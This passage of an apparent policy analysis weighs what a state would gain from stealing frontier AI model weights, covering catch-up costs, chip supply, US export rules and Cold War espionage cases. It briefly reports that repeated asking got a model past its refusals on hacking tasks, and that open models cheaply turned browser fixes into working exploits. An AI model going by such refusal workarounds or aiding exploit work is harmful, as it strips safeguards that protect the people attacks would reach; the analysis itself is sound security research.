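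A state that wanted the best model in the world would have lost its advantage much sooner. Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 on November 18, 2025, after just over three months. By the time Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.7. Stealing GPT-5 would have kept the state ahead of countries that relied on open-weight models, but not level with the United States.

### The falling cost of catching up

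Another way to value stolen weights is by the training cost they save. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this approach in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), estimating that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $250 million a year later and about $60 million the year after that.

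Ord's factor fits separate estimates of its two parts. The eight-month halving from better methods equals a factor of 2.8 a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives about 4.2.

The fall could be much steeper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computing power so far. It estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. At that rate, matching the $1 billion model after one year would cost $17 million to $63 million in computing, even if chips got no cheaper. The overall figure depends partly on subjective weights for the different capability levels. It may also be too high if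 the most efficient models were trained on the answers of stronger ones or trained specifically to do well on the tests.

Running costs fall too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds from historical prices that the cost of a given benchmark result drops by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same range, with an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of them in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on tests than in general use.

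A stolen model doesn't become more efficient by itself. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures are based on advertised prices, whereas a thief would pay only for computing. Even so, a state might abandon a stolen model once it could freely download an equivalent that cost less to run.

The cost of training the best model is rising by a factor of 3.5 a year on Epoch's figures, and the saving from stealing the newest model is rising with it. Ord, by contrast, was considering a future in which developers stopped scaling up training and this cost no longer grew. The saving understates the value of the theft to a state that couldn't train such a model at any price because it lacks the chips or the expertise.

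### Whether the decline makes theft pointless

There is a good case that stealing a model already on sale is hardly worth the trouble. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee finds several possible motives weak. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. It might sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but the buyer could get an open-weight model for free that is only a few months behind. Banerjee also expects the weights to reveal little about how to build better models, apart from the architecture, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents.

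Publishing the stolen weights would be risky for a state, because the developer could have trained the model to respond to a secret passphrase and could use it to prove where the published copy came from. Banerjee thinks activists might publish a stolen model for ideological reasons, but that a government would probably not, to avoid the diplomatic damage.

A more plausible motive is to remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. Open-weight models have weakened this motive too. AISI found that safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its hacking tests, and that when DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, asking again a few times got past the refusal. A state would gain from stealing a restricted model mainly if that model could do something the open ones couldn't.

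Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be one that speeds up AI research and that its developer is using internally but hasn't released. He� imagines a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way, which Banerjee thinks would make it far easier to overtake the leader.

The fivefold speedup is hypothetical, and stealing GPT-8 would not be enough to leapfrog OpenAI, which would still have the model too. In three months, OpenAI would make 15 months' progress at the old pace while a country without the model made three, so the gap would widen by a year's work. If the country stole the model and had the chips to use it equally well, the gap would stay the same. Avoiding another year's lag could still be worth far more than a few months' use of a public model, especially if the next generation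 sped up research even more.

### Abilities that need only brief use

Some discoveries stay useful long after the model that made them is out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

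A state that had stolen one of these models and found the same weakness would need the model only until it understood the attack. The attack's value would then depend on how long other people kept using the weak algorithms, which could be years. If the state had stored intercepted messages, it might be able to read them even after everyone had stopped using those algorithms. In the value formula, a discovery like this adds a lump sum that doesn't shrink when a better model comes out.

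That sum is hard to estimate. Because the methods are secret, outsiders can't judge how much computing or expert help the discoveries took, or whether a thief would have known where to look. The weaknesses may be difficult to exploit, since they pose no immediate threat. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others with similar models may soon do the same, and the thief would then no longer be the only one outside those companies to know.

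Hacking can also produce results within days. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker would have had a short time to strike. GLM-5.3's weights are free, so nobody needs to steal them. A stolen model would add only the attacks that open models can't yet manage, such as those Kimi K3 failed at in the Chrome tests.

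A state can also use a stolen model to train its own models. Once it has the weights, it can distil the model without needing fraudulent accounts or facing usage limits, and it can record the full reasoning that developers hide from customers. Its own models would retain what they learned this way after the stolen model became obsolete.

### Stealing again

A state can renew a fading advantage by stealing the next model. If each stolen model stays ahead for seven months, five thefts would cover about three years. If each attempt carried a 30% chance of punishment, the state would have a 17% chance of avoiding punishment for all five, as calculated earlier. If half of its attempts failed, it would need about ten, and its chance of avoiding punishment would fall to about 3%.

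Those odds hold only if every attempt carries a separate risk. An intruder who stays hidden in a developer's network, or an employee who keeps passing on files, might copy several models before anyone notices. Discovery would probably lead developers to tighten their security. Banerjee suggests that attackers might therefore get only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if they got many.

Distillation gives some idea of how persistent such a campaign can be. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. A way into the systems that hold the weights would be much harder to replace than a customer account, so repeated theft of weights should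 be easier to interrupt.

A state that expects only one chance to steal a model has a reason to wait. It might pass up a public model that would be out of date within months and save the attempt for an unreleased one that speeds up research, though the developer may improve its security first.

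## Data on chips: using stolen weights, and losing supply

A state that saves its one attempt for an unreleased research model will still need chips to run it. A shortage limits what the state can do with the model, which lowers V in the break-even formula. Chips also affect the penalty, because the United States can threaten to cut off the supply of a state that buys or rents them from abroad.

### Ord's argument about running costs

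Ord argues that stolen weights are worth less if AI progress comes from using more computing to run models (inference). Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better the longer they work. In research that Ord cites, using ten times as much inference on a task often improved results as much as using three to ten times as much computing in training. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the inference needed to get these better results.

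Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $100 million to train and $100 million a year to run at the scale the thief wants. Stealing it halves the first year's bill. Then suppose the developer improves the model by using 100 times as much inference on every task. Running the same number of tasks now costs $10 billion a year, so the theft saves only about 1% of the first year's total. A thief with a fixed number of chips could do only a hundredth as many tasks.

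The argument follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions only partly match current conditions. Developers are still scaling up training, so the thief's saving is still growing.

Developers can also use heavy inference during training, by having one model work at length on many problems and training the next model on the best results. Anyone who steals the new weights gets the benefit of that work without paying for it. Ord discusses this kind of training but doesn't apply it to theft. The more developers train this way, the weaker the argument about running costs becomes.

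### Uses that need few chips

Ord is considering a thief who wants to use the model at a scale comparable to that of today's leading models. An intelligence service may want to use it at a much smaller scale.

American developers keep the size of their models secret, but a Chinese model gives a rough guide. Z.ai designed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. At one byte per parameter, that is about 3 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip holds 288 gigabytes, so two servers with eight chips each could hold the model and leave room for its working memory. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times, and at that price 16 of them would cost about $1 million a year.

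Sixteen chips are enough to produce many cyberattacks. The attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 produced cost roughly $1,000 each, which would pay for 16 B300s for a little under nine hours. Even if a stolen frontier model used ten times as much computing per attack, the same chips could produce about 100 attacks a year. Defenders already do security work with AI models on their own machines. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by running GLM-5.2 on machines it controlled, after American models had refused to help.

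The table applies the same arithmetic to larger users, with one copy of the model for every 16 chips. Each copy can handle many requests at once. The two data centres use other chips, so their rows are only rough conversions of their computing power.

| User | B300 chips | Copies of the model | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking team | 16 | 1 | $1 million |
| Research group | 1,000 | 62 | $63 million |
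| Huawei's data centre at Horinger | 32,000 | 2,000 | $2 billion |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 450,000 | 28,000 | $28 billion |

If every task needed 100 times as much inference, the hacking team would need 1,600 chips and $100 million a year to do the same amount of work. A large state could afford that, but a poor one would struggle. But Ord notes that a user could spend 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a hard mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else. Searching for a weakness in widely used cryptography would be an obvious use. Renting 1,000 B300s for a month costs about $5 million, far less than a successful attack would be worth. Extra inference doesn't always help, because many methods plateau, though Ord reports that developers are quickly finding ways past this.

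Research needs more chips than hacking does. A few dozen copies of the model might be enough to assist a small team, but the team also has to train models to test new training methods. Banerjee's hypothetical GPT-8 makes OpenAI's research five times as fast. Suppose a thief's researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, and the stolen model makes only the other half of their work five times as fast. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the original time, so the thief's research is only about 1.7 times as fast. The thief would still fall further behind OpenAI, though less quickly than without the model.

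### How much computing power China has

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its size for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on the buildings, worked out how much heat the units could remove and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to judge which chips the buildings contained.

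The result is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a common unit. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

By the same sales estimates, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, they are equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of Colossus 2 alone.

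New production is further behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's 2026 flagship. Together, these differences give Nvidia roughly 25 times as much new computing power. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the main near-term bottleneck. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

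China can use far more computing power than Huawei's chips provide, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of US technology controls, compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. IFP, an American think tank, estimated how large the gap between the two countries in new chips would be if China got no American ones.

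| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| All computing power available (Rhodium Group) | 6 times |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | 14 times |
| Nvidia's 2026 output against Huawei's (Somala and Bye) | 25 times |
| New computing power in 2026 with no US exports or smuggling (IFP) | 21 to 49 times |

The difference between the first and last rows is a rough measure of how much China depends on American chips, although the first row counts chips from all years and the last counts only new ones.

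Even the smallest of these gaps would prevent China from using a stolen model as widely as its American owner could, but it would still allow a few important uses. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls can hurt a whole AI industry more easily than stop a single training run, because a country can concentrate its chips on one project. A government could do the same for a stolen model. Horinger could run about 2,000 copies at the standard rate if Huawei's chips ran the model as efficiently as Nvidia's.

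Stolen weights probably wouldn't run well on Huawei chips at first. The thief would have to adapt a model built for American chips to Huawei's hardware and software, and the delay would matter when the lead lasts only months. Renting American chips abroad would avoid that work but risk discovery. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how published Chinese models run on American chips in other companies' data centres. Those models have open weights and don't need to be hidden, but a state with a secret copy of an American model would be safer keeping it on its own machines.

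### Russia and North Korea

Russia and North Korea have no chip designer comparable to Huawei, and the United States bars both from buying advanced AI chips. They can't easily buy from Huawei instead. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

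Neither country could run a stolen model for its whole economy, but both could probably get 16 chips through a front company. North Korea's hackers already steal large sums of cryptocurrency for the state, so a model that is better at hacking than the free Chinese ones could help them steal enough to cover its running costs.

Cutting off chip sales is also a weak threat against these states. A country that already can't legally buy advanced chips has almost nothing to lose from a US ban on sales. Tighter policing of smuggling would hurt more, but the United States government wants that anyway. The threat works best against a state that still gets a lot of American computing power, which in 2026 mainly meant China.

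### What China could still lose

**Legal imports.** In December 2025 the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists it as the most advanced Nvidia chip approved for sale there. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licences case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, the conditions included limiting sales to approved customers and giving the US government a share of the revenue. The H200 is faster than any AI chip Huawei sells. IFP argues that such sales add to China's computing power without displacing Huawei, because Huawei can't supply the whole market and Beijing will require some buyers to use Chinese chips anyway.

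These sales are easy to stop. The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026) reports that Nvidia had suspended some shipments to China by November 20.

For years Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this to official opinions from 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were on the rental market.

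The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce rule in force since November 19, closed much of this route. Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide significant computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau decides applications case by case. It also requires licences, with an exception for American companies, for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

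The limit on rented computing does not apply to small customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies above a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule adds data centres together only if they are linked. A hacking team with 16 B300s would use well under a tenth of the threshold. The rule could therefore disrupt the training of Moonshot's next model without affecting an intelligence service that rented a few servers through a front company.

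**Smuggled chips.** Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips, became the best-known smuggling suspect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone to China. On November 23, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), but didn't claim to have proved that any had happened. Bot Mutiny also cites reports that one of the seven is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips and has promised to challenge the listing.

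The Megaspeed case shows that Commerce can list a company because of a risk, so Washington could act on a suspected weight theft without revealing all its evidence. That raises q, the chance of punishment. But Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, so the listing took most of two years or longer. Rhodium Group recounts reports that officials held up the listing for months after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. A penalty that slow would arrive long after a seven-month lead had ended.

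After November 2026 China could still get computing power through the H200 licences, any rentals the bureau chose to permit, rentals below the threshold and any smuggling that continued. In Rhodium Group's model, withdrawing the H200 licences and strictly enforcing the American limits on renting and smuggling would double the American advantage in available computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times.

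The loss would also grow with time. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. A state that lost all new supply would keep its old chips, but they would soon provide only a small share of the world's AI computing power.

### Months gained and months lost

The Business Times gives the first indication of how much the limits might delay Chinese developers. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expected to take 12 months or longer if it lost all access to computing abroad.

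Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but hadn't done so by November 26. One source attributed the delay partly to American developers' better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to release it by the end of the year, but the source said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The existing delay is therefore mostly evidence about distillation. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes a total loss of access.

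If the forecast is right and the United States cuts off access because of a theft, Moonshot would release two major models over two years instead of four. If each model represents six months of progress at the old pace, Moonshot would end the two years 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been. The theft would have given it a one-time gain of about one lag, which Epoch AI estimates at seven months on average.

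Comparing 12 months with seven isn't quite fair, because the gain comes first and shrinks, while the loss starts small and grows. If one month of lead held for one month counts as one unit, a lead that starts at seven months and falls steadily to zero over seven months is worth half of 7 × 7, or about 25 units. A developer working at half speed falls half a month further behind every month, and its losses add up as follows.

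| Time since losing access | Months behind its usual pace | Total loss (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 9 |
| 10 months | 5 | 25 |
| 14 months | 7 | 49 |
| 24 months | 12 | 144 |

The loss equals the gain after about ten months and is almost six times as large after two years. With a 50% chance of success and a 30% chance of punishment, as in the earlier example, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain after about 13 months.

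Fewer releases might not slow Moonshot's progress proportionately. Moonshot could learn from other developers' published work while it waited, so each late model might be as close to the frontier on release as an earlier one would have been. Its customers would then just use older models for longer. The average age of Moonshot's newest model would rise from three months to six. The resulting loss would be 72 units over two years, still about three times the gain.

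So losing all overseas computing looks like a bigger penalty than the ordinary benefit of one stolen model. But the comparison leaves out a lot. Moonshot is only one company, and developers with more chips of their own would suffer less. A thief could also use the stolen model to train better ones, which would offset some of the delay. A government that expected the race to end in six months would count only 9 units of loss against 24 of gain.

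### Whether existing limits can deter

This loss is hard to use as a deterrent because much of it has already happened, even though nobody is publicly known to have stolen any weights. A would-be thief is deterred only by the penalty that theft would add. If Moonshot is going to lose its rented chips anyway, the 144 units don't count toward that penalty.

The official explanations support this objection. The Bureau of Industry and Security is worried that Chinese companies could use rented chips to build models that help with weapons development, espionage and "algorithmic theft", but it doesn't describe the limits as punishment for past theft. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". An unconditional refusal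 gives China no reason to change its behaviour.

The timing weakened the connection further. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that the rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that access to chips depends more on American politics than on what Chinese hackers do.

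The reply to this objection is that Washington can still either tighten or loosen access to chips. It could withdraw the H200 licences after a theft, or offer more access on condition of restraint. Losing a benefit deters as much as a new sanction of the same size, and the case-by-case licences would be a convenient way to grant such a benefit.

Besides tightening, Rhodium Group modelled a relief scenario in which Chinese firms rent computing power through the large American cloud companies. The table compares its 2030 estimates for relief and strict enforcement. The last column is simple division and assumes that the United States has the same amount of computing power in both cases.

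| Growth of China's own chip production | US advantage with relief | US advantage with strict controls | China's computing power with relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 times | 17 times | 3.4 times as much |
| Fast | 3 times | 5 times | 1.7 times as much |

Relief would therefore be very valuable to China if Huawei struggled, but less so if it did well. Current policy could reduce the value of the offer. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the new limits restrict China's access in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own advanced chips. Relief would also be worth less to companies that couldn't afford to rent much more computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion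 in 2025 alone.

Renting chips would make a better conditional benefit than selling them, because an American cloud company can close an account in minutes, but nobody can take back an H200 that has reached Shanghai. The company could also watch for signs that a customer was running a stolen model.

Making the bargain believable is harder. China would have to trust that it would keep its access if it didn't steal, and the past year gives it little reason to. Washington eased limits on H200 sales in January, then restricted renting in November. Rhodium Group thinks U.S. policy will most likely muddle along between relief and tightening, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the people with influence at the White House change. That would leave China unsure what it would gain by restraint or how it would be punished for theft.

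### Whether chip limits encourage theft

Chip limits may also raise the gain from stealing weights, because training a frontier model takes far more chips than running a few copies of it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without export controls. At that price, computing power for a training run would cost $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion, and stealing the weights would save the larger amount.

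A longer lag makes theft more tempting. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all came under pressure in the same month, and puts the American lead at three to six months, growing to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. If the lag grows from six months to nine, the stolen lead starts larger and lasts longer, and the gain in the units above rises from 18 to about 40, a factor of 2.25.

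But a thief with fewer chips can do less with the model. If the limits halved the number of copies it could run, and the benefit fell in proportion, the gain would be about the same as before (2.25 × 0.5 is roughly 1.1). The halving wouldn't affect a hacking team that needs only 16 chips, so the whole increase would remain. Chip limits therefore probably do little to discourage theft for espionage, and may encourage it, but they reduce what a state could gain from using a stolen model across its economy.

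No public evidence shows that a chip shortage has led a state to try to steal weights. The nearest comparison is distillation, which involves copying a rival model's answers, but it is a poor comparison because distillation is cheap and useful even for a developer with plenty of chips.

Anthropic wants the United States to protect the American lead by both tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from these measures. But a longer lead would also make its weights more worth stealing.

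## Historical studies of what states gained from stolen technology

No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so the best evidence of what a state gains by stealing technology comes from the Cold War. Records are available because Russia opened many of its archives, a KGB officer copied thousands of documents for French intelligence, and an East German spy database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

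These records come from the thieves, which matters because victims' losses are a poor measure of what the thieves gained. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) found that American companies' revenue fell by about 40% within five years of a successful theft, but found no evidence that China gained export market share.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British scientific report which concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. The Stanford historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that the Soviet government did nothing with the report at first because German troops were advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a research project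 in September 1942, but by early 1945 it still had only about 1,000 people.

The most useful material came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who went to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment on. Fuchs told them that its atoms often split spontaneously, so a bomb has to compress the plutonium very quickly with a shell of explosives. In June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki two months later.

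After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the project unlimited resources, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes it as an exact copy of the American one. Holloway thinks it followed the same design but probably differed in detail. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that they copied the design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Khariton's team still checked everything themselves because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

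Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project range from six months to about three years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, says the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that espionage saved roughly two to three years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, estimated one or two years at most in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years.

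The people closest to the project had reputations to protect. After the failed coup of August 1991 discredited Russian intelligence, it released its files on the bomb, and former officers claimed the credit. The scientists responded by publishing records of their own work. Flerov therefore had a reason to play down the spies' contribution. Frank Close, a physicist who wrote a biography of Fuchs, rates it more highly. He believes the information Fuchs passed on formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon*.

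Close's view is compatible with a saving of only a year or two, because problems other than the design also delayed the project. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, had first promised a bomb for 1947. The Soviet Union then struggled to find uranium, and its first plutonium reactor broke down and stayed shut for a year. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany at the end of the war. Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, so the find may have helped that part of the project as much as a good deal of spying.

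Stolen research could also mislead. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem. Only one group saw the intelligence, and the design it pursued did not work. The first hydrogen bomb design that the Soviet Union tested, in 1953, came from Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and he served nine. Other spies escaped punishment. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) describes an agent named Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for 70 years.

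No government appears to have imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union for the theft, but the theft may have harmed Soviet interests indirectly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the Fuchs revelations influenced President Truman's order of March 1950 for an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable design. Truman had other reasons to hurry, including the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, so it is impossible to say how much the theft contributed to the American lead.

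The Soviet Union didn't stop stealing technology, and it is hard to think of a penalty that would have kept Stalin from stealing atomic bomb technology. Holloway argues that Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger and would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman had told him. Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority when the war had just killed 26 or 27 million of his people. Of the three cases here, this one is closest to that of a state that believes it is in a race for decisive capability.

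### The Farewell documents

In 1970 the Soviet leadership reorganised its collection of foreign science and technology around a new KGB unit, Directorate T. A few American officials suspected a large operation but couldn't prove it. Then, in 1981, French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the stolen material. Vetrov, whom the French code-named Farewell, photographed 4,000 documents for them. Weiss, who worked on the US National Security Council and helped plan the American response, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that the documents named more than 200 officers who were collecting technology abroad.

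The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives the fullest public figures. It doesn't name the organisation that prepared it, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that it was the CIA. The American government published the report while arguing for tighter export controls, so it had an interest in making the losses look large. However, many of the numbers come from the Soviet government's own internal evaluations.

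In the Soviet programme, weapons designers asked for particular Western documents or equipment, and the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms development, compiled their requests into a list with a budget for each item. It then gave the list to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. Each year the commission reported how many requests the collectors had met and how much money this had saved.

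Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. They brought back over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents, and Soviet industries reported saving about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs.

These savings were less than the commission had set aside to buy the material. Its fund in the late 1970s was about half a billion roubles a year, or 2.5 billion over five years if it stayed the same. The comparison is rough, because the collectors may not have spent the whole fund, the savings cover only some of the acquisitions and leave out capital costs, and Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings. But the figures give little reason to think that the programme paid for itself through savings on research alone.

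The time savings look more impressive. Documents on the American F-18 fighter gave Soviet engineers the technical basis for a new generation of aircraft radars. The Soviets estimated that the documents saved them five years of development and work that would have cost $55 million in the United States. Stolen technology could cut up to two years from projects at an advanced stage and up to five from those at an earlier stage.

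Yet the Soviet Union's new weapons, though more sophisticated, took about as long to field as before. Stolen documents could shorten research without improving manufacturing. The American analysts thought that Soviet basic research was sound and that the weaknesses lay in the later stages of designing, testing and integrating complicated systems and then making them in large numbers.

### Copied IBM computers

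The Soviet Union modelled its Ryad series of large computers on IBM's 360 and 370. In the mid-1970s, the ministry responsible for computers was still asking the KGB for technical documents on the 370 and information about IBM's next projects. Soviet engineers also copied chips, and their version of Intel's 8080A processor kept some of the original part number.

The Soviet Union did not catch up by copying. Weiss estimates that it was more than ten years behind in computers and microelectronics in the early 1970s. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the gap at 15 years.

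One explanation is that copying itself kept the country behind. A country can't start copying a machine until the original exists, and then it has to obtain the machine, work out how it was made and set up production. If that takes seven years, the design is already seven years old when the first copy leaves the factory. Engineers who spend those years reproducing someone else's machine also get less practice at designing their own. According to the 1985 analysis, the gap would widen as chips became more complex, because copying one would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering the manufacturing process.

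This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Weiss also blames poor quality control and badly organised factories, and the United States had refused to sell the Soviet Union its most powerful computers since 1974. The 1985 analysts believed that the Soviet Union had recently narrowed the Western lead, particularly in microelectronics, which is hard to reconcile with Sagdeev's figure of 15 years. The Soviet Union might also have been even further behind without copying.

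In the terms of Sytsma's model, each stolen computer narrowed the gap once, but the Soviet Union's own rate of improvement stayed too low to keep the gap from widening again.

### How the West responded to Farewell

The United States and its allies used Vetrov's documents to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and sources. Weiss says this caused Directorate T's operations in Europe to collapse. The allies also tightened export controls.

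Weiss also thought the CIA could arrange for the KGB to obtain products that would pass inspection and fail later, since Vetrov had supplied the list of items the KGB still wanted. According to Weiss, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. These claims rest mainly on Weiss's account of his own project.

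The sabotage hurt the Soviet state itself, unlike the prosecution of a spy. But Weiss says the Soviets never discovered it, and a government can't be deterred by a penalty it doesn't know about. In the break-even formula, faulty goods reduce V, the value of what the thief steals, and leave P, the additional penalty, unchanged. Weiss thought discovery would have helped the United States just as much, because the KGB's customers would have distrusted everything it brought them.

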